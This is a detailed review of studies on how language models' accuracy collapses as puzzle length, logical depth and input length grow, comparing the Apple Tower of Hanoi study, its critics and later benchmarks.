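The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long written reasoning, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a standard model on the same base. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. A solution could use more moves than necessary, but it failed if any move was illegal.

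| Puzzle | Moves needed at size *n* | Size at which reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to *n* | by about 30 blocks |

Models fail more often as a given puzzle requires more moves, but the number of moves doesn't predict which puzzles are harder for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, five-disk tower almost every time and could make a hundred correct moves on a larger one. Yet it made a mistake as early as the fourth move of the river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger river crossings, so the training data may have included little of this puzzle.

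The paper identifies three regimes when comparing the matched pairs. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both scored zero, even when the standard models could use an equal number of tokens on repeated attempts. Written reasoning therefore increased the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, but did not prevent the collapse.

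Two further findings drew most of the argument. One was that the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this drop as a sign that extra computation while answering stops helping beyond some level of difficulty.

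They also put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Some critics suggested that the models already knew this famous procedure and so gained nothing from being given it. In response, the revised paper repeats the test on Checker Jumping, again with no improvement. This second test is weaker than it looks, because the procedure supplied for Checker Jumping tries out legal moves and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, whereas the Hanoi procedure gives each correct move directly.

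### Room to write the answer

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured how much text models could output rather than how well they could reason. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution for twelve disks fits within a 64,000-token limit, but one for thirteen does not. Someone repeating the experiment had also seen a model stop partway through, writing that it would do so "to avoid making this too long".

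The token-limit objection is right about the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above twelve disks from the revised paper. But the objection does not explain the collapse at eight disks. That solution takes 255 moves, which at Lawsen's rate of 10 tokens per move is about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. However, the revised paper reports that the first wrong move on eight-disk towers typically comes around move 40 or 50. These answers contained illegal moves, which cutting an answer short would not produce.

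*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. No single answer was long, yet the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the towers it could not solve, so the length of the final answer cannot fully explain the drop in effort. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

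The experiment ran ten trials per size with one model. Splitting the answer also doesn't solve the other problem, since every short answer still has to be right. The result weakens the argument that output limits caused the failures, but it doesn't show whether the model lost track of the solution or made an isolated mistake.

### Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was correct. With a boat that holds three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had marked models down for failing to find one. The revised paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because the models they tested were already failing at three pairs.

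When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with crossings in a two-person boat, including the three-pair case, or in a four-person boat. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

The solutions show why. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so every crossing is safe, and repeating these two trips takes 100 pairs across in 197 moves. With five pairs and a boat for three, couples have to split up, few sequences are safe, and the solver has to search for one. The easy version is still a fair test of whether accuracy holds up as solutions get longer, although Shojaee and colleagues have a point that the larger boat changes the puzzle. Accuracy on that version stayed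 flat for nearly 200 moves, while the same model failed on Hanoi at a similar length.

### Writing the moves or writing a program

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. He ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably, but the result is unsurprising because this program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

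Shojaee and colleagues answer that this is exactly why a program would reveal little. They compare the models to a student taking an integration exam, where software could produce the answers but the teacher wants to know whether the student can do the work.

The two sides describe different abilities. The program for fifteen disks is the same as the program for three, so writing it does not get harder as the tower grows, and success shows that a model knows the method. Only listing the moves tests whether it can follow the method for hundreds of steps. Asking for the program makes sense when the goal is to solve a tower, but the list of moves better shows whether a model will stay accurate through a long deduction that has no ready-made program.

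In a smaller complaint about Blocks World, Lawsen pointed out that the prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, although the grading also accepted longer ones. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

### Sudden breakdown or many small slips

A constant error rate per move could produce the "collapse" at eight disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if a model has the same chance of a slip at every move and never corrects itself, each extra disk roughly squares its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of towers such a model would solve.

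| Disks | Moves | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% | Step accuracy 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 2 | 66 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each column drops sharply when plotted against the number of disks, although the model itself doesn't change. Making a model ten times less likely to slip delays the drop by only three or four disks. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern well at the end of its curve. It solved 18% of eight-disk towers. Squaring that rate gives 3% at nine disks, or fewer than one expected success in 25 attempts, and the paper reports a collapse at nine.

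Shojaee and colleagues dispute that this kind of accident explains the result. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so a long answer gives it more chances to pick a bad one. To rule this out, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at "temperature zero", where it always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, so random token choice is not the cause. But a model can also rank a wrong move highest, and such errors add up in the same way.

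The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a constant slip rate. If a model slipped at a constant rate and typically went wrong at move 40 or 50, it would finish only about 60% of five-disk towers. Claude solved nearly all of them. Its first mistake also came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. Larger puzzles seem to make each move less reliable, perhaps because the models have more disks to track or have seen fewer such towers.

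*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the effect of the number of moves from that of the number of disks. Its tower always has ten disks, and the model must give the opening moves, from the first few to a few dozen or more. Random labels on the disks prevent it from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve the paper derives for small random errors that accumulate, and the paper concludes that reasoning had not failed. Because the number of disks was fixed, only the number of moves can explain the decline. Accumulated errors are therefore enough to produce a collapse, although on Apple's towers errors also seem to become more frequent as disks are added.

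### Newer models, more puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine families of puzzles. The additions included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every logical condition holds. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, at five or six levels of difficulty. Average accuracy fell with every level, most steeply between the third and the fourth.

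The stronger models failed later. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. But the ranking changed with the type of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most others failed from the third. Yet on the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at the fourth level, where Gemini 3 Pro and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. Nearly every model failed at Sudoku from the first level. The paper describes its levels in words, such as "long-horizon planning", so readers can't tell how far the newer models got beyond Apple's eight disks.

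Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to brittle rules of thumb. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a model that applies the correct algorithm with a small, constant error rate will also drop abruptly, as the table above shows and as a formula they use implies. They define a collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, but this does not separate the two cases, because every falling curve has such a point.

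Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve much longer problems in Blocksworld, the same kind of puzzle as Apple's Blocks World. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they gave the model the rules, one solved example and a shuffled list of facts about which block stands on which. One series of problems had twelve towers and a single target block to dig out, and the towers grew from about ten blocks to about a thousand. Removing a block takes two steps, lifting it and putting it down.

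The model solved 10 of the 11 problems of up to 405 steps, each with the shortest possible plan. It solved three of the next five, the longest with 619 steps, and none after that. In a second series, the number of towers, their height and the number of target blocks all increased together. The model solved every problem of up to 422 steps and one of the 18 longer ones. LAMA, a conventional planning program with a 60-second limit, solved only the two easiest problems in the first series. Bohnet and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which the best models of that year, including GPT-5, produced valid Blocksworld plans of up to 1,194 steps.

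To check that Gemini was not relying on familiarity with toy blocks, the team rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a network of nodes. Gemini solved about as many, including one with 989 steps, though it also failed on some easy ones. It did worse when the team changed the task itself by putting two target blocks in each tower, so that it could no longer deal with one tower at a time. Most of its valid plans were then roughly a quarter to a third longer than necessary. Gemini seems to have a procedure that suits one kind of problem and to adapt it poorly to a similar kind.

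The written reasoning grew with the plan, at about 47 tokens per step, so a 400-step plan took about 19,000 tokens. It did not shrink before the failures. Unsuccessful attempts tended to use the most tokens, and Bohnet and colleagues suspect that the reasoning exceeded the model's output limit. The fall in effort that Apple reported is therefore not a general property of reasoning models. This fits Bubeck's view of the Apple result, although neither study tested the OpenAI models he had in mind.

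But accuracy still falls more sharply than a constant error rate per step would predict. At a constant rate, a model that solves half of all 550-step problems should solve about a third of those with 665 to 995 steps. Gemini failed all twelve in the first series. The input had also grown to several thousand shuffled facts, so the length of the text may explain some of these failures.

### What follows from a collapse

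Six of those twelve failed plans had exactly the right number of steps but contained an error, as you'd expect from a solver that uses the right method and makes a mistake. Others stopped hundreds of steps early. Both kinds of failure score zero, as would a plan from a model that couldn't work out how to begin. To tell these failures apart, researchers need to see where an answer first goes wrong and how. *LEAD* (2026), for instance, has models write out the position after every move, which separates choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks.

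The cause of a collapse may not matter much to a user. A model that knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but cannot reliably carry out 255 moves is not robust at that length. A collapse shows this only for one model working unaided on one puzzle. It does not establish a general reasoning depth that applies to other problems, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a hundred moves on one puzzle and fewer than eleven on another. It also does not limit what a larger system can do with such a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a flawless solution over more than a million moves.

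The puzzle studies provide the least evidence about scale, because none of the experiments changes the number of parameters while holding the rest fixed. A collapse in them therefore cannot show that more parameters would fail to help. Utsho and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not produce robust reasoning. One of their comparisons seems to support this, since Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, broke down more often than any other model, including DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. But the two come from different companies and differ in their training data and methods. Shojaee and colleagues added another matched pair in the conference version of their paper, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, but again the two models are the same size and differ in their training to reason.

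## Logic chains: where recent models fail as depth grows

Deduction from a list of rules involves less choice than solving a puzzle, because the solver only has to keep applying the rules until the answer follows. Researchers can also control or measure the depth of every question. But five recent tests give very different results for how many steps models can manage. In one, GPT-5.5 scored only 67% on yes-or-no questions at depth 20, while in another, models small enough to run on a home computer scored close to 100% on chains of 64 steps. Much of the difference arises because the tests define a step differently.

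### Proofs that branch

The GPT-5.5 result comes from ProloNg, the test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues. They illustrate a problem of depth four with a question about office permissions:

- An employee may access a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training.
- Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee.
- Verification requires a background check.
- A background check requires a confirmed identity.
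- The HR portal is an authorised system. Alice has completed her training and has a confirmed identity. May she access the portal?

*Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, tested eight reasoning models released in 2026 on whether a statement can be proved from a set of rules. The rules are in Prolog, use meaningless names and come in random order, and the models have to answer without running a program. Each depth has 200 questions, one provable and one unprovable for each of 100 sets of rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept pace with GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. An earlier abstract of the study stated that all eight models fall to chance as depth grows, but the full paper makes this claim only for most of them.

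The proofs branch, though the paper describes each one as a simple chain because every statement has only one rule and there are no dead ends. Many rules have two or more conditions, as the first two do in the example, and the solver has to prove each condition separately. Depth measures only the longest branch. A typical proof establishes 21 statements at depth 4, about 230 at depth 10, and about 5,600 at depth 22.

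The curve looks different when we count statements instead of depth. The table compares the average accuracy of four open models with that of a hypothetical model that makes a mistake on 0.4% of statements, never recovers, and guesses after any mistake.

| Depth | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements to establish | 21 | 57 | 119 | 229 |
| Measured accuracy (%) | 98 | 90 | 84 | 70 |
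| Constant slip rate of 0.4% (%) | 96 | 90 | 81 | 70 |

The two rows of percentages nearly match, so the formula *p*ⁿ describes these models well if *n* is the number of statements. At depth 20, a proof has about 4,300 statements, and GPT-5.5 scores 67%. By the same calculation, it makes roughly one error per 4,000 statements, which makes it far more reliable than a model that gets lost after twenty steps.

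The match does not prove that each statement carries a fixed risk of error, because the text also gets longer with depth. In a version of the test that kept the text fixed, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked the same four models questions of depth 0 to 10 about 50 sets of rules, each about 2,600 tokens long. A question of depth 0 only requires finding one fact in the text. The models answered 99% of these correctly when the text was short, but 86% when it was 2,600 tokens long. In the longer text, accuracy fell to 68% at depth 10. Text length and question depth therefore lowered accuracy by comparable amounts, 13 and 18 points, and some of the apparent reasoning errors were failures to find a fact in the text.

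The models' explanations also show that their correct verdicts overstate how much of the proof they followed. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable, usually claiming that some condition had no support when the text contained that support. It was right about 91 of the unprovable statements, but only 11% of those explanations named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable at this depth, and the summaries of its reasoning named the missing fact in 34 of those cases. GPT-5.5 sorted these explanations, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand.

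### Finding a path through a graph

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a route between numbered points, given a list of one-way links. In one small example, the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the model must get from 5 to 6. Point 5 links to 4 and 3, but going to 4 leads only to a dead end at 1, so the correct route is 5→3→6.

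They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs to determine which first step is right, which is two in the example. They varied lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of links leaving the start from 2 to 16, with ten graphs for every combination. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They also ran OpenAI's larger o3 on a few settings.

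As lookahead grew, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly to zero. For the reasoning models, the drop came at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more first steps to choose from. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the routes when there were two possible first steps and none when there were more.

In a second version, each link becomes a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and the model only has to name the next step of the proof. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64, although the graphs were the same as before and the answer was a single word. Accuracy levelled off at about 50% when there were two possible first steps and about 25% when there were four, which is what guessing would achieve.

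To remove the dead ends, the researchers also gave the models plain chains of up to 1,536 links. The models got further on these, but their accuracy still fell on long chains. When the list gave the links in route order, however, all the models were nearly perfect. So the models could follow a long chain, and their errors on long chains came from having to find each next link in a shuffled list.

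DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports this explanation. The researchers read 20 cases with lookaheads of 300 or more in which the model wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 it had overlooked a link along the way, and in 5 it had missed one of the links leaving the start. After the mistake, it reasoned correctly, but along the wrong branch. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so truncated answers cannot explain the collapse.

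With ten graphs per setting, each graph changes the score by ten percentage points, so the exact shape of the drop is uncertain. The input also grows quickly, since a graph with a lookahead of 100 and 16 first steps has at least 1,600 points. The models date from 2024 and 2025. How much the drop matters in practice depends on the field. In a large graph of facts drawn from Wikidata, about 99% of pairs have a lookahead below 100. In a collection of mathematical proofs, half are longer than 16 lines, though the number of lines is only a rough measure of lookahead.

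### Equal variables

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* uses a task even closer to the chain of ages. The model receives a list of equalities, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and must determine whether two variables are equal. Each list contains random equalities among up to 144 variables and usually comes with ten questions. A question's depth is the smallest number of equalities needed to connect its two variables.

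On lists of 144 variables, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 0.04% of questions at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The paper attributes this growth to errors that accumulate along the chain, but if the chance of error per step had been constant, the error rate would have risen to only about 0.09%. The measured rate roughly doubled with each additional step, so the chance of error per step must have increased with depth. If the doubling continued, the model would be wrong every time by about depth 14, though data that end at depth 7 are a weak basis for that forecast.

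DeepSeek-V3.2 without written reasoning failed much sooner. It was wrong on 4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and about 85% at depth 3. The last figure is worse than random, although the paper calls it near-random. Two variables linked by a chain of equalities are always equal, so the right answer is "yes" at every depth, and at depth 3 the model mostly answered "no". This also makes the depth curves a weak test, because a model that always answered "yes" would make no errors on them. The overall scores avoid this problem because they include unequal pairs.

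Those overall scores show clear progress. On the hardest kind of list with 144 variables, the study found error rates of about 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1% for GPT-5-mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with written reasoning. R1's error rate rose above 10% on the hardest lists of 200 variables, even with a single question per list. Its errors peaked on the lists with the longest chains.

### Steps of unequal size

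*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* uses three kinds of problems, each with 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model starts with the digits 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid and applies instructions such as "rotate by 90 degrees" or "shift the middle row left". In the second, it tracks seven variables that hold different digits, while the instructions move the digits around or replace one with the sum of two others. In the third, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry among ten characters. The model must work out every relationship that follows from each step and, at the end, say how one character regards another.

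The benchmark tested five models on 40 problems of each kind and length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. None is a reasoning model and all were old by 2026, which the paper lists as its main limitation. For each model and kind of problem, the paper estimates the step accuracy *p* for which *p*ⁿ best fits the measured accuracy. For the three strongest models, *p* is between 0.92 and 0.99 on grids and variables. The table compares Claude's measured accuracy with the accuracy its fitted *p* predicts, in percent.

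| Number of steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, measured | 98 | 90 | 68 | 58 | 55 |
| Variables, *p* = 0.987 | 94 | 88 | 77 | 68 | 52 |
| Grid, measured | 58 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Grid, *p* = 0.929 | 69 | 48 | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| Relationships, measured | 35 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Relationships, *p* = 0.863 | 48 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The formula *p*ⁿ fits the variable problems well, given that a score from 40 problems can easily be off by 15 points. On the grid problems, accuracy falls faster than predicted and then levels off, as it would with a mixture of easy and hard problems. The paper reports that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation on both tasks, which is hard to reconcile with some of its data. DeepSeek solved 38% of the five-step variable problems and 53% of the twenty-step ones, but its fitted curve predicts 79% at five steps.

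The paper gives Claude a 50% horizon of about 4.7 steps on relationship problems, the best of any model. This estimate, which comes from the fitted value of 0.863, is too high, since the table shows that Claude solved only 35% of the five-step problems. The benchmark contains no shorter problems, so nobody has measured where Claude's accuracy falls to 50%. More than half of its correct answers also followed faulty intermediate steps.

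But a step here takes much more work than one on the grid. Ten characters form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them. If the model had to judge all 45 pairs at each step, misjudging one pair in 300 would be enough to lower its step accuracy to 0.863. That error rate per pair is close to the slip rate per statement that fits the open models on ProloNg. The scoring may also be stricter than the description suggests. Guessing "ally" or "rival" for a single pair would often be right, yet most of the models scored zero on anything longer than five steps.

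The researchers suspect that the transformer's design causes the collapse on relationships. When they instructed Claude to restate every relationship after each of fifteen steps, it still solved none of 20 problems. But its answers grew by only 6%, to about 1,360 tokens. At that length, fifteen restatements of 45 pairs would leave about two tokens per pair, so the model can hardly have followed the instruction. Labelling each character's position instead raised the score to 20%. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which varies depth separately from the richness of the logic, argues that such failures come from training and are not fundamental to the architecture.

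### Sixty-four clean steps

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) made their test as simple as they could. In a three-step problem, the model gets the rules "if X0 then X1", "if X1 then X2" and "if X2 then X3", along with the fact that X0 holds, and has to say whether X3 is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The real problems use random labels, and their length doubles from 1 step up to 128, with 20 trials at each length.

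Most of the sixteen open models tested, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, were perfect or nearly perfect up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, only two fell below 95%: a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 70%. If the smaller model had a constant error rate per step, its 70% at 128 steps would imply 84% at 64 steps, but it scored at least 95% there. With 20 trials, that difference could be chance.

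The correct answer to every one of these questions is "True", so this result does not necessarily contradict the other tests. The seven models without reasoning training all scored 100% at 128 steps, but their answers were limited to 128 tokens, too few to write out the chain. They may have tracked it internally, since combining links in pairs would take only seven rounds, or they may have recognised a typical logic exercise and given the usual answer. The reasoning models had room to write out the steps, so their results are better evidence that the chain itself was easy. In the worked example, the rules also appear in the order of the chain, the arrangement that made Rameshkumar and colleagues' models nearly perfect.

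Adding irrelevant rules reduced accuracy more. The researchers kept the chain at four steps and added up to 128 such rules. Seven of the sixteen models eventually fell below 95% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B was the first, scoring 90% with 32 extra rules, and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64. Several others scored 100% throughout.

The models did worst on contradictions. The researchers added to a five-step chain a statement that the third item, X2, was false, although the rules implied it was true, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. The small models without reasoning training never gave that answer, and the two larger ones gave it once in 640 trials. The reasoning models gave it in 8% to 73% of cases. However, the prompt did not tell the models what to answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything, including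 the conclusion being tested. The scores therefore mix missed contradictions with different readings of the instructions. The results also strengthen the doubt about the long chains, because a model that always answered "True" would score 100% on chains of any length and zero on contradictions, as most of the models without reasoning training did.

### The five tests compared

| Test | Task | Models | Trials per setting | Where accuracy falls | Shape of the curve |
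|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Negheimish and colleagues | Is a statement provable? | 8 reasoning models from 2026 | 200 | After depth 10 for most, 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, 16 for GPT-5.5 | Sharp drop against depth; close to *p*ⁿ against the number of statements |
| Rameshkumar and colleagues | Find a route, or the next step of a proof | 5 models from 2024 and 2025 | 10 | Lookahead of 100 to 200 with numbers, 10 to 64 with sentences | Sudden drop |
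| *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* | Are two variables equal? | 7 models, with and without written reasoning | Usually 10 questions per random list | Depth 2 for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning; errors under 1% at depth 7 for DeepSeek-R1 | R1's errors grow faster than *p*ⁿ predicts |
| *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* | Track a grid, variables or relationships | 5 older models without reasoning training | 40 | Gradually on variables, within 10 steps on the grid, before 5 on relationships | *p*ⁿ fits variables well, the grid roughly, relationships poorly |
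| Islam and colleagues | Does the last item in a chain follow? | 16 open models | 20 | At 128 steps for two models | Flat to 64 steps for most |

### Why the breaking points differ

A breaking point of "20 steps" means little without knowing how much work a problem requires outside its longest chain. ProloNg's proofs branch, so a proof with twenty levels contains thousands of statements, whereas an unbranched chain of 64 steps contains 64. Models can also fail on problems that have many branches but little depth. On the algebra problems in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), seven models solved every expression with up to 12 parallel branches, each producing a partial result, but their performance collapsed between 20 and 30 branches. Models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters failed at the same point.

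Irrelevant material lowers accuracy most when it looks relevant. Islam and colleagues meant their extra rules to share no terms with the chain, so a solver who starts from the given fact never encounters one. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built extra rules that reuse terms from the real ones. Across 2,880 problems, they separately varied depth, the number of "and" and "or" conditions, and the number of extra rules. Accuracy fell as each increased. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 held up best against the extra rules. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) likewise found that irrelevant text lowers accuracy more, and makes models reason for longer, when it resembles the question. The wrong branches in Rameshkumar and colleagues' graphs are an extreme case because they start at the same point as the right one and are about as long.

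In tests by Zheng and colleagues, models also did better when the right answer was "True" than when it was "False" or "Unknown". A test in which the answer is always "True" will therefore overestimate the depth at which models fail.

Wording also affects accuracy when the logic stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer errors on the equality problems when the prompt described them as connections in a graph, but stating the rules of equality or giving worked examples hardly helped. Rameshkumar and colleagues' models also solved problems on much larger graphs when the links were written as pairs of numbers rather than as sentences with invented words. Those sentences are more abstract, in that a model has seen fewer problems like them, but they are also longer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

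A limit on output can itself create a breaking point. On ProloNg, the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out before they answered, even at depth 10. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. That is at most about 13 tokens for each statement in a provable case at depth 16, which might be enough for a terse proof, but fewer than four at depth 22. These three models cannot have written out the longest proofs in full, even though they stayed well below the limit, so raising it would help them only if they also used more tokens.

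All these scores describe models working without tools. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest ProloNg problem in about half a second. Because the problems are already written in Prolog, a model that could run the interpreter would only have to copy the rules correctly. A short search program would also find the routes in Rameshkumar and colleagues' numbered graphs, but for the versions written in sentences, the model would first have to translate every sentence without a mistake.

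## Long inputs: accuracy when only the amount of text grows

To measure the effect of text length alone, researchers take a problem that a model already solves and add irrelevant text, like the pages about the weather inserted into the chain of ages. The depth stays the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the added text. But this test can't distinguish between a model that overlooks the statements it needs and one that finds them but draws the wrong conclusion.

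### Early tests of position and padding

The first tests mainly measured how well models found information. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) placed the document containing an answer at different positions among irrelevant documents, and also had models look up one entry in a long list. No model did equally well at every position. Accuracy was highest when the needed information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, as *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts.

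Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, padded each question to several lengths, with different kinds of text in different places. Accuracy fell in every version, at lengths far below the maximum the models could accept. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to do worse on these questions, so the falling loss that scaling laws describe doesn't guarantee better reasoning over long text.

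The part of the input that models recall worst has since changed. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally recalled text near the end best. On long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

### Reciting the facts and still failing

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, set out to rule out overlooked facts as an explanation. They put the facts needed for each problem at the very start of the input, where earlier work suggested models find them most easily, and the question at the end. Essays by the programmer Paul Graham filled the space between. The four tasks were adding three of fifty listed variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming exercises. For the mathematics, the facts included the worked steps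 of the solution.

In separate runs, the models had to copy out the facts and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the exam questions perfectly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. Yet its accuracy on those questions fell from 63% to 39%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so after correcting for guesses, the share of questions it worked out fell from about 51% to 19%.

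The copying test shows that a model can find the facts on request, but this doesn't prove that it found them while solving the problem. In one published answer, the model found a fact it needed and then failed to use it. The problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and 25,000 blank spaces separate these facts from a question about x3. The model wrote that x2 is 100, and in the next line that it did not have the value of x2 and so could not answer.

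Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could not read it, but the question was still 30,000 positions away from the facts. In a third, they put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts and the question were next to each other. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

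| Added text | Variable sums | School mathematics | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 88 | 63 | 57 |
| Essays between facts and question | 11 | 76 | 39 | 10 |
| Blank spaces between them | 48 | 81 | 43 | 26 |
| Masked text between them | 47 | 67 | 42 | 7 |
| Blank spaces before both | 77 | 78 | 44 | 39 |

Accuracy falls on every task when masked text separates the facts from the question, even though the model has nothing extra to read. It also falls on every task when blank spaces come before the facts, which gives the model more to read but leaves the facts just as close to the question. Longer inputs therefore lower accuracy through at least two separate effects, and their relative size depends on the task. Moving the blank spaces from between the facts and the question to before the facts recovers 29 points on variable sums but makes almost no difference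 on exam questions.

A simple remedy supports the view that length itself lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 67%, close to the 71% it scored without filler.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly with up to 30,000 blank spaces. On the other tasks, GPT-4o's largest loss at that length was 7 points, while Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics and lost at most 4 elsewhere. The figures for Claude are unreliable because two different tasks have identical rows. These models were not tested with the essays, which had hurt the small models most, and they differ from Llama and Mistral in training as well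 as size.

### Varying text and operations separately

*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator of school mathematics problems that controls both the amount of text and the number of arithmetic operations. Each problem begins as a network of quantities. If tomatoes cost one dollar and eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes, finding the price of eggs takes one operation. To lengthen the text, the generator adds quantities that depend on the ones needed for the answer but never affect them, such as the price of a cheese that costs three dollars more than eggs. A solver can ignore the cheese when finding the price of eggs, but the sentence about it looks just like the sentences that matter.

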